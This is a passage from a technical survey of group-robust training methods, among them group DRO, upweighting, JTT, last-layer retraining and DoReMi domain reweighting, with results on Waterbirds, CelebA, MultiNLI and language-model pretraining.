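A fairer test of adaptive weights compares them with fixed weights after tuning both. Sagawa and colleagues ran ERM, upweighting and group DRO over the same range of penalties, and stopped each at its best epoch (pass through the data). For upweighting, they sampled equally from all groups. They also tried group DRO with the adjustment for small groups, but only at one penalty strength, to limit the number of extra settings tested for group DRO.

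| Worst-group test accuracy, % | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, upweighting achieves most of the improvement. Group DRO scores 3.4 and 5.6 points higher than upweighting, or about 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors based on the paper's reported uncertainties. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds may also come partly from the adjustment for small groups, because group DRO without it scored 84.6% and 86.0% in the earlier, less thoroughly tuned experiments.

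The evidence for adaptive weights is much stronger on MultiNLI. Group DRO beat upweighting there by 12.9 points, about six standard errors, and upweighting did worse than ERM. Equal sampling draws each of the 1,521 examples in the smallest group about 23 times per pass. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss is no longer high, whatever the group's size.

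All these results depend on validation data with group labels, because the researchers used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the penalty, the stopping point and the value of C. On Waterbirds they also balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, which made these choices easier than they would be in practice. A random fifth of data with the training proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so one misclassified image would change that group's accuracy by seven points. The accuracies are now dated, since ResNet50 and BERT were standard models at the time, but the comparisons between training methods shaped much of the later research.

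### Why the weights drop out

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that accounts for the failure seen in experiments. The theorem covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to training examples and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss, including upweighting and group DRO.

The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector x_i, so every training step adds a linear combination of the input vectors to the parameters. The weights change how much of each vector a step adds but cannot introduce a new direction. If the input vectors are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits every example, so all the methods reach it if their training error goes to zero.

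Suppose the training data has two examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with target 0, and the parameters start at zero. Training can only reach parameters of the form a x₁ + b x₂. Fitting both targets requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Raising the weight of x₂ a hundredfold makes the model fit x₂ sooner, but the final parameters are still (2/3, −1/3, 1/3).

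Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They then extended the theorem to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, provided that each example's weight settles at a positive value.

Classification needs a slightly different argument, because the usual loss never reaches zero. The margin u of an example measures how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, and for large margins the loss is close to exp(−u). Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives w exp(−u) = exp(−(u − log w)), so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by log w. A weight of 100 reduces it by 4.6, which is a large change to a margin of 5 but a negligible one to a margin of 5,000. Because the margins keep growing as training continues,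 a linear model approaches the classifier with the largest minimum margin, whatever the weights.

This explanation suggests changing the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, studied losses that fall more slowly, in proportion to u^−α when the margin u is large. A weight w has the same effect on such a loss as dividing the margin by w^(1/α). With α = 1, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 100, however large the margin becomes, so the weights continue to affect the final classifier.

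The theorem also applies to weak regularisation. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network with a parameter penalty still reaches a training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by an amount that shrinks with √ε. In the six-digit experiment, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, while a penalty of 10 led them to different parameters and kept the training loss above zero. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues needing very large penalties.

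The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which applies to linear or extremely wide models after unlimited training. The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments show that group DRO can improve greatly on ERM when training stops earlier. Zhai and colleagues accept this for easy tasks, but cite benchmark studies of real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ERM even with early stopping.

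### Weights before the end of training

If weights affect the speed of learning but not its end point, stopping early should preserve their effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, tracked this in a small image network. Their training data had 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it improved on all four together and could tell them apart by about step 70.

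They explain the delay with a simplified model that has squared loss and a freely adjustable representation of each example. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the model takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones, or 3.2 times as long for R = 10. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency make the two times equal, but the weighted and unweighted versions eventually reach the same solution. The analysis covers whole classes, not groups within a class, but it fits the ERM results on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% after one pass to 60.0% after 300.

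Another way to keep the weights effective is to train fewer parameters. In last-layer retraining, a developer keeps most of a trained network fixed and refits only its final linear layer, often on data that this layer cannot fit perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best fixed weight for a rare class in this setting. Let p be the rare class's share of the data, and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of retraining examples. For two bell-shaped classes and squared loss, the weight of a rare example relative to a common one should be

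ρ = (1 − p)/p + [(1 − p)/p − 1] × δ/(2p − δ)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency ratio, and the second corrects for limited data. With p = 0.2, the ratio is 4. If the layer has 500 inputs and the developer has 2,500 examples, δ is 0.2 and the best weight is 7. With 1,250 examples, δ reaches 0.4, or 2p. The correction then becomes infinite, so no finite weight can equalise the two classes' errors.

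The correction helps more in some cases than in others. For classes 4 standard deviations apart, with δ = 0.2, their equations give a worst-class error of 9.4% without weights, 5.7% with the standard weight of 4, and 5.5% with the corrected weight of 7, so the standard weight provides most of the benefit. Discarding common examples until the classes are equal in size gives 9.1%, only slightly better than using no weights, because it leaves so little data. In tests on photographs from CelebA and another image collection, Stromberg and colleagues confirmed that smaller retraining sets need larger weights.

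### Setting the weights with held-out errors

Group DRO has a further difficulty with networks that fit all their training data, because the training losses that set the weights no longer indicate which groups the model performs badly on. Martinez Gil, Bertran and Sapiro (2024), in *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers*, address this with bi-level group DRO, which splits the data in two. The model trains on one part for a pass, and the program then measures each group's error on the other part. Before the next pass, it raises the weights of groups with high held-out error by the usual multiplicative rule.

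A model can have zero training error on waterbirds on land and still misclassify a third of the held-out ones, in which case the group's weight keeps growing. There is also less risk of overfitting to the held-out data, because they influence the model only through a few group weights. The paper bounds the difference between held-out and true worst-case error using the number of possible weightings and the size of the smallest held-out group, but not the number of network parameters. The bound is loose for small groups. With 100 held-out examples in the smallest of four groups, 100 possible weightings and 95% confidence, it allows a difference of 21 percentage points.

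The second part of the method is a tempered loss, which makes the final classifier depend on the weights. When an example is correctly classified with a large margin, the loss divides that margin by the group's weight q, a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, the margin is counted as ten times its real size, so training does little to increase it further. For linear classifiers, Martinez Gil and colleagues prove that the final margins required of the groups are proportional to their weights, so groups with higher weights end up further from the decision boundary.

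The experiments compared the methods on Waterbirds, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), HAM10K (images of skin lesions) and Adult (census records), without early stopping or a strong penalty.

| Worst-group test error, % | ERM | Group DRO | Bi-level | Bi-level with tempered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8 | 33.2 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
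| HAM10K | 16.1 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Adult | 44.1 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

Using held-out errors to set the group weights made the larger difference on Waterbirds, halving the worst-group error with the ordinary loss. This seems to conflict with a strict reading of the theory, in which the group weights have no effect on a network that fits all its training data. The likely reason is that training stops after a finite number of passes, while the weights still have some effect. Changing the loss alone did not help. Group DRO with a slowly falling loss of the kind Wang and colleagues proposed had an error of 36.3%, which fell to 15.2% when held-out errors set the weights.

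The final error of 10.1% means a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, about the same as the 90.5% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with a strong penalty and the adjustment for small groups. Bi-level training thus achieves a similar result with less need to tune regularisation.

On Waterbirds, Martinez Gil and colleagues also trained separate models for a compromise score that weights average error at 10% and worst-group error at 90%. Their best method scored 18.8%, but the model trained only for the worst group would have scored at most 10.1%, because average error cannot exceed worst-group error. A small change in the training objective nearly doubled the error, so the method may be less stable than the small variation between data splits suggests.

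Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, give the held-out validation data a larger role. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns an input into a list of features, and a final linear layer. They train the linear layer on the training data, using a group DRO objective with a penalty for unequal group weights. They adjust the encoder and the penalty's strength together to reduce the largest group loss on the validation data. This saves a developer from having to train a separate model for each penalty strength and compare them.

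This saves tuning but protects less against overfitting the held-out data than the earlier method, in which that data affected the model only through the group weights. An encoder with millions of parameters could fit the validation examples as closely as networks fit ordinary training data, and the validation losses would then no longer show which groups need more weight. Measuring the finished model's worst-group accuracy would take a third set of examples with group labels.

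## Wrong or missing group labels, and cheaper alternatives

Group DRO can correct only failures that its groups separate from the rest of the data. A group's average loss can hide a small subset with a high loss. If 5% of a group's examples have a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the group's loss is 0.195, so a group with a uniform loss of 0.3 gets more weight. Raising the first group's weight would not help much, because it would raise the weight of all the group's examples equally.

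Finer groups expose more failures, but smaller groups have noisier loss estimates. Taking the maximum over groups makes this worse, because it favours groups whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose every group has the same true loss and 25 examples, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 1. With four groups, the highest estimate is about 0.2 too high on average, and with 64 groups it is almost 0.5 too high.

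Sagawa and colleagues tested both problems at once on CelebA. They withheld the gender label and gave group DRO a substitute attribute correlated with gender, plus four irrelevant attributes. These five yes-or-no labels and hair colour make 2⁶ = 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM, so the imperfect groups gave 84% of the improvement over ERM.

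A rough calculation shows why a substitute attribute can work. Blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set. If an attribute matched gender for 95% of people, the blond people it marked as male would be about 1,318 men and 1,144 women. Blond men would then make up 54% of that group, enough for their loss to dominate the group's average. If the groups used only attributes unrelated to gender, blond men would make up about 5.7% of every blond group, and reweighting the groups could not give them more weight than other blond people.

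When groups are defined by class and attribute, wrong class labels can also put examples in the wrong groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2%. If groups are assigned using the flipped labels, a 10% error rate moves about 350 landbirds into the group labelled "waterbird on land", which keeps only about 50 real waterbirds. The group's loss stays high because most of its labels are wrong, so group DRO gives it more weight.

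### Training twice

Just train twice (JTT) uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels on the training data:

1. Train a model with ERM and stop early, before it memorises the rare examples.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each of these examples many times in the training set.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged set.

The developer chooses the stopping point and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so JTT still needs group labels there.

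The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how well this works. Let ρ be the share of examples whose background matches their class, and ε the share for which the first model's prediction does not follow the background. The proportion of minority examples among the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

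With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. Repeating each misclassified example 50 times would raise the minority share of the enlarged training set to 57%.

Real errors can be less informative about group membership. After one pass through Waterbirds, the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues had 86.2% training accuracy, or about 660 errors. The two minority groups contain only 240 images in total, so at least 420 of the errors came from the common groups.

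JTT is also slow, because the second model trains on a much larger set. In *Discovering Latent Groups*, which repeated each misclassified example 50 times, JTT took 567 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 20 minutes for ordinary training followed by refitting the last layer. JTT is even more sensitive to wrong labels than group DRO, because a mislabelled example counts as an error by the first model and enters the second training set many times. Jo and colleagues cite earlier results in which 20% label noise cut JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 6.0%.

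### Partial labels and discovered groups

If some examples have group labels, a model can predict the rest. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the labelled examples to train a classifier to recognise the attribute, such as the background. It then predicts the attribute for every training example, combines the prediction with the known class to form groups, and runs group DRO on them. Another method, GIC, learns to predict the attribute by comparing the training data with a second dataset with different group proportions.

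Other methods discover groups without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups* introduces neural classification trees, which begin like JTT but keep the division between correct and incorrect predictions as part of the model. After a short first round of training, the method splits each class into an "easy" branch for correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch for the others. It trains a separate output for each branch and can split the branches again. To classify a new image, the model predicts the class of the highest-scoring branch.

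The paper trained ResNet50 networks this way on Waterbirds and CelebA, using group labels only for the final evaluation. On test images, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO with full labels. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers, not from new runs under the same conditions, so small differences mean little. On CelebA the trees also had lower average accuracy, 88.4% compared with 92.8%.

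Finding groups from the first model's errors fails when the rare examples are not hard for that model. In one of the paper's tests, the network had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after training on data with 95% of the 8s removed. ERM already classified most 8s correctly, and the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, no better than ERM's 93.9%. Group DRO with true labels reached 96.8%.

A different approach is to find groups by examining why a model made its predictions. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the prediction, then clusters similar heatmaps. A person then decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on nine image datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Eight of these datasets had only 800 training images, with eight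 in each rare group.

SpRAy gave usable group labels on five of the nine datasets, usually only after someone had drawn the clusters by hand. In one set of tissue images from two hospitals, colouring was correlated with diagnosis. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on these images from 42.1% to 75.6% with true group labels, but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's. On a set of smiling and unsmiling faces, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with SpRAy's labels and only 4.8% with true labels, even though just 20% of the images in one of the rare groups that SpRAy found belonged there. The likely cause is chance in choosing the final model, because each rare group had only two validation images.

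### Balanced subsampling and refitting the last layer

Balanced subsampling also uses group labels but needs less computation than group DRO. It discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images, so each pass takes about a twentieth of the time. On CelebA it leaves 5,548 of 162,770. The groups then count equally without any weights, but the model loses most of the information about the common groups.

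Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a form of last-layer retraining. It keeps the features an ERM network learned from the full dataset and refits only the final layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The assumption is that ERM learns useful features of the bird but gives too much weight to the background.

For example, suppose the last layer adds a bird feature with weight 1 and a background feature with weight 2. Each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data the background no longer predicts the class, so refitting the layer moves the background weight towards zero and the waterbird's score towards +1.

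*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compares these methods by training only a last layer for each on fixed ResNet50 features. Three of the methods used group labels to fit that layer, and ERM used none.

| Worst-group accuracy, % | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0 | 41.6 |
| Balanced subsampling | 63.2 | 75.3 |
| Group DRO, last layer only | 65.4 | 75.7 |
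| DFR | 81.2 | 85.1 |

Subsampling did almost as well as group DRO here, but group DRO usually trains the whole network, and when it does, it scores about 90% on both datasets. DFR had an advantage on Waterbirds because it used a separate set of images with 202 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training data. On CelebA it still did best, although its separate set had only 81 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training data. DFR used images the network had not trained on and averaged over ten balanced samples, while plain subsampling used one.

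Delzer and Bender show how much DFR depends on fresh data. They trained a small network (ResNet-18) on each dataset with ERM, then tried to correct it with either group DRO or DFR, using true group labels. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets, and higher accuracy averaged over groups on five. Group DRO took several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand, while DFR typically took a few. The datasets had so few images that even the longest run finished within two hours.

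This comparison was unfair to DFR. To give all methods the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 images from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. The exception was a set of ovarian follicle images, where DFR used 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. DFR beat group DRO there, with a worst-group accuracy of 70.8% against 66.7%.

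Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a more resource-intensive method in the same study, had the highest group-averaged accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It generates altered images that change the model's prediction, asks an expert whether the true class has changed, and adds to the training set the images that exposed a shortcut. It needs no group labels, but the expert in these tests was another model, trained on balanced data that a developer with this problem would not have.

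### How much do full labels add?

Jo and colleagues compared methods that use different amounts of labelling on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and its groups combine toxicity with mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or black. The image models were ResNet50 networks, except where an earlier paper had used a different one, and the text models were mostly BERT.

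| Worst-group accuracy, % | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 |
| DFR, refitted on training images or comments | training and validation | 90.2 | 80.7 | 58.0 |
| JTT | validation | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| SSA | validation | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| GIC | validation | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
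| POTER | validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |

POTER, the paper's own method, builds a reference set from validation examples in the rare groups and uses a pretrained network to turn every example into a list of features. It then calculates how far the training examples of each class would have to move, in total, to match the reference examples of that class. Each training example gets a score f, which measures how much this total would rise if the example had more weight. POTER sets the example's weight in proportion to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, and trains one model with those weights. Group DRO also uses an exponential formula, but its weights depend on loss. POTER's weights depend on similarity to rare examples, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 52.2% for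 group DRO.

The table does not support a ranking of the best methods. Jo and colleagues copied most of the competing results from earlier papers, which tuned their models differently. The 0.3-point gap between POTER and group DRO on Waterbirds is also no larger than the variation between runs. In addition, the table lists only the weaker version of DFR. *Discovering Latent Groups* reports 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA for the stronger version, which refits on held-out images.

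Once the validation data has group labels, labelling the training data too seems to add little on these benchmarks. SSA runs group DRO on predicted groups and comes within two points of group DRO with true groups on all three datasets. POTER needs few labels for its reference set. Cutting the set from 599 Waterbirds images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%.

### Coverage for the worst group

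Some applications need a reliable statement of uncertainty more than a single best answer. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It computes a score for each example in a labelled calibration set, with higher scores where the model gave the true label less support. It then picks a threshold that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

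The 90% coverage applies to the data as a whole, so coverage can be much lower for a rare group. Octadion and colleagues found this on Waterbirds with a last layer trained by ERM on features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The prediction sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration data, so covering 91% of the other images was enough to bring the average to 90%.

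Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage from 51% to 85% without retraining the model. Across four networks and two datasets, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. The result also held for a ResNet50 trained in full on Waterbirds. Group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8%, but with separate thresholds, the models trained with and without group DRO both covered about 86% of the worst group.

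Separate thresholds are designed to equalise coverage, so their advantage over robust training on this measure is partly built in. They do not make the model's best guess more accurate, so a developer who needs correct answers still has to improve the model. In the CLIP example, the average prediction set for a waterbird on land grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. There are only two classes, so at least 28% of these larger sets contained both labels and gave no information about the bird.

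Separate thresholds also need group labels for the calibration data and, unlike group DRO, the attribute of each new image. A classifier can predict the attribute instead. With predicted groups, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of dataset, network and training method. However, the attribute classifier was trained on labelled data, and when the images show people, the law may forbid developers to infer the attribute.

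### When group labels are worth paying for

Group labels are needed first on the validation data, because without them a developer cannot tell whether a rare group has a problem or whether a remedy worked. Even this can be expensive. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so finding 100 of them in a random sample would take about 11,700 labels. If a model's accuracy on those 100 were 85%, the estimate would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Searching among images likely to belong to the rare group would take fewer labels.

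Labelling the whole training set is harder to justify. CelebA has eight times as many training images as validation images, and SSA matched group DRO using group labels for only the validation images. Full labelling makes sense when the labels are almost free, as when a dataset already records each example's hospital or region. It also makes sense when the training set has only a few hundred images, because labelling is then cheap and automatic discovery is least reliable. For a large dataset, a developer could label a few hundred extra examples from the rare groups, keep them out of the first round of training and try DFR before paying for more labels.

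If many class labels are wrong, correcting them may be a better use of the same money. Group DRO lost 18 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA when a tenth of the class labels were flipped, far more than it lost on either dataset when SSA predicted the groups.

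## Groups of unequal difficulty and loss measured against a reference

Group DRO can give too much weight to correctly labelled examples that are inherently hard to predict, as it can to mislabelled ones. In language modelling, for instance, the next word of a news story is harder to guess than the next word of a standard legal clause, so even the best possible model would have a higher loss on news.

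Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.4 on group A and 0.1 on group B, and the current losses are 1.5 and 0.6. With equal starting weights and η_q = 0.5, ten steps of the multiplicative update at these losses give A a weight of 0.989 and B a weight of 0.011. Nearly all the weight is then on A, whose loss can fall by at most 0.1, even though B's could fall by 0.5. A better algorithm would not help, because the objective is the worst-group loss, which is lower for a model with losses of 1.45 and 0.6 than for one with losses of 1.5 and 0.1.

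Excess loss corrects for difficulty by subtracting a reference model's loss on the same data. If the reference model reaches the minimum loss on both groups, the excess losses are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Ten steps of the same update now give A a weight of 0.119 and B 0.881. The ranking of the two models also reverses, because the model with losses of 1.45 and 0.6 has a largest excess loss of 0.5 and the other has 0.1.

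Using excess loss also changes the prediction in the two-source example of Mohri, Sivek and Suresh. Group DRO predicts "yes" with probability 1/2, while minimising the largest excess loss raises this to 4/5. The lowest possible losses are 0 for the source that contains only "yes" and 0.69 for the noisy one, and a prediction of 4/5 leaves each source 0.22 above its minimum.

### The baselined loss

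Oren and colleagues derived a correction of this kind for language models whose groups are topics. Write p(x|z) for the true probability of sentence x within topic z, and p_θ(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss on the topic then splits into two parts:

E[−log p_θ(x)] = E[−log p(x|z)] + E[log p(x|z) − log p_θ(x)]

The first part is the topic's entropy, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's, and it is zero only when the two match. The baselined loss, log p(x|z) − log p_θ(x), keeps only this second part. If nothing caps the weight of a topic, the objective becomes

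minimise over θ: max over z of KL(p(·|z) ‖ p_θ)

The entropy of the topics adds the same constant to every model's average loss, so it does not affect ordinary training. It matters when training minimises the maximum loss over topics, because a topic with high entropy can have the highest loss even if the model fits it well.

A simplified version of the paper's toy example shows the effect. News consists of four equally likely sentences and reviews of two, and the model must divide its probability among all six. Making the plain losses equal gives each sentence a probability of 1/6, so news gets two-thirds of the total. Making the baselined losses equal gives each topic half. The imbalance can be far larger in real text, because entropy adds up over the words of a sentence. If news sentences had 10 nats more entropy than reviews and the topics shared no sentences, making the plain losses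 equal would give news about 22,000 times as much probability as reviews. Oren and colleagues found that, without the baseline, a model trained on Yelp reviews and newswire concentrated almost entirely on the newswire.

Nobody knows the true probability of each sentence, so Oren and colleagues estimate each topic's entropy with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it and is fitted mostly by counting pairs of words. They subtract the bigram model's average loss on a topic from the neural model's average loss on the same topic.

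A bigram model ignores most of the context, so its loss is higher than the true entropy. An error shared by all topics is harmless because it lowers every model's largest excess loss by the same amount, which leaves the best model unchanged. Suppose the estimates for groups A and B are 2.4 and 1.1, each 1.0 too high. The excess losses become −0.9 and −0.5, so B's is still larger by 0.4. Errors that differ between topics are harmful. If the estimate for B were 1.5 too high instead, B's excess loss would be −1.0, and A would again get most of the weight.

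### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a different baseline. They subtract the lowest loss that any model in the chosen class can reach on each test distribution, and call the difference regret:

minimise over f: max over P of [R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′)]

Here R_P(f) is the expected loss of model f under distribution P. Regret and baselined loss agree when the model class contains the best possible predictor for each group. Otherwise, regret also removes the loss caused by the limits of the class. If a group follows a curve and the developer can use only straight lines, no line can remove the resulting error, so that error should not increase the group's weight.

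Their numerical example has two groups. Every outcome in the steady group is 0.1, while outcomes in the noisy group are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must make the same prediction for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
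| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6, while minimax regret selects 0.3, which is closer overall to the two groups' averages of 0.1 and 0.5. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 but raises the steady group's loss by 0.21.

Minimax regret can also choose badly, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Three models have losses of 0 and 1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.51 and 0.4 on two groups. (The paper has 0.5 plus a small amount in place of 0.51.) DRO picks the third model. Minimax regret picks the second, which is 0.01 better on the first group and 0.5 worse on the other. This happens because the first model sets the reference loss for the first group at zero, which neither of the others comes close to, so the difference of 0.01 between them on that group decides the result. Agarwal and Zhang point out that overfitting could produce a model like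 the first.

A weak reference causes the opposite error. If the reference for group B has a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.1, B's excess loss is zero and the group gets hardly any weight, even though the model could still improve on it a great deal. This is a particular danger when the reference is trained with ERM. On Waterbirds, for example, ERM's poor performance on waterbirds on land would be mistaken for inherent difficulty. Fitting a separate reference to each group avoids the problem, but it requires a model for every group and leaves little data for the references of small groups.

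### DoReMi

Excess loss became widely known through its use in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Developers pretrain on text from many sources, which they call domains, and must decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treated the domains as groups and used group DRO to choose the proportions. Their method has four steps:

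1. Train a small reference model on the existing proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on excess loss.
3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training.
4. Resample the text in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

In the second step, the program draws examples equally from all domains and subtracts the reference's loss from the proxy's loss on every token (a word or piece of a word). It sets negative differences to zero, because the multiplicative update is designed for nonnegative losses, and averages the results for each domain. It then updates the weights with a step size of 1 and mixes in a 0.1% share of equal weights to keep every weight above zero.

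Setting negative differences to zero on each token can make a domain's measured excess loss higher than its true average. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the average excess loss is zero, but the method records 0.25. Two domains with equal average excess loss can therefore get different weights.

This method uses group DRO only to find the proportions, then discards the robust proxy model. Xie and colleagues used reference and proxy models with 280 million parameters to set the proportions for a model with 8 billion. Their main test was on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. Its creators had chosen the default proportions by judgement. Averaged over five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a baseline trained on the default proportions.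 The model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation used to train the large one, so reaching that accuracy took about 46% of the baseline's computation in total.

The new proportions differed greatly from the defaults. The share of Pile-CC, a set of general web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that learning from the domains in between carries over to the others.

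They also tested each term of the excess loss separately. One version favoured domains where the proxy's loss was high, but such domains may be too noisy to learn. The other favoured domains where the reference's loss was low, but the proxy may have already learned these. Neither version matched the accuracy of the full method.

A larger proxy did not give better proportions:

| Size of reference and proxy | Average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model | Loss on its worst domain |
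|---|---|---|
| Default proportions, no proxy | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

The 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss in every domain than an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the proxy scales the loss by the weights, whereas the main model samples by them. They suggest a version of group DRO that resamples. The large proxy also produced different weights, with the biggest increase going to OpenWebText, another set of web pages, instead of Pile-CC. Since both sets of weights beat the defaults, some of the benefit may come simply from using more web text than The Pile's creators did.

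On a second dataset, the eight-domain GLaM, one round of the method did no better than equal proportions. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference on the proportions from that round and ran the method again. The second round did as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. This improvement supports the concern about weak references. A third round changed almost nothing.

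### Adjusting the proportions during training

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) adjusted the proportions while training the final model, so they needed no proxy. They removed parts of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to make models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, then trained these smaller models on another 50 billion tokens to recover the lost ability. Removing parts had harmed performance on some kinds of text more than others. With the original proportions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did better than expected on computer code from GitHub and much worse than expected on C4, a large collection of web text.

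The expected losses served as the reference. For each domain, Xia and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of Llama 2 models of different sizes and read off the loss that a 1.3-billion-parameter model would have if trained from scratch. At regular intervals their method, dynamic batch loading, measures the loss on held-out text from each domain and updates the proportions:

q_g ← q_g × exp(max(L_g − L_g,ref, 0)), rescaled to sum to 1

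The program then samples the next batches in these proportions. If the loss on C4 is 0.1 above its reference and the loss on GitHub is below its own, the ratio of C4 to GitHub rises by about 10.5% per update and doubles in seven updates. The proportions stop changing once the loss on every domain is at or below its reference.

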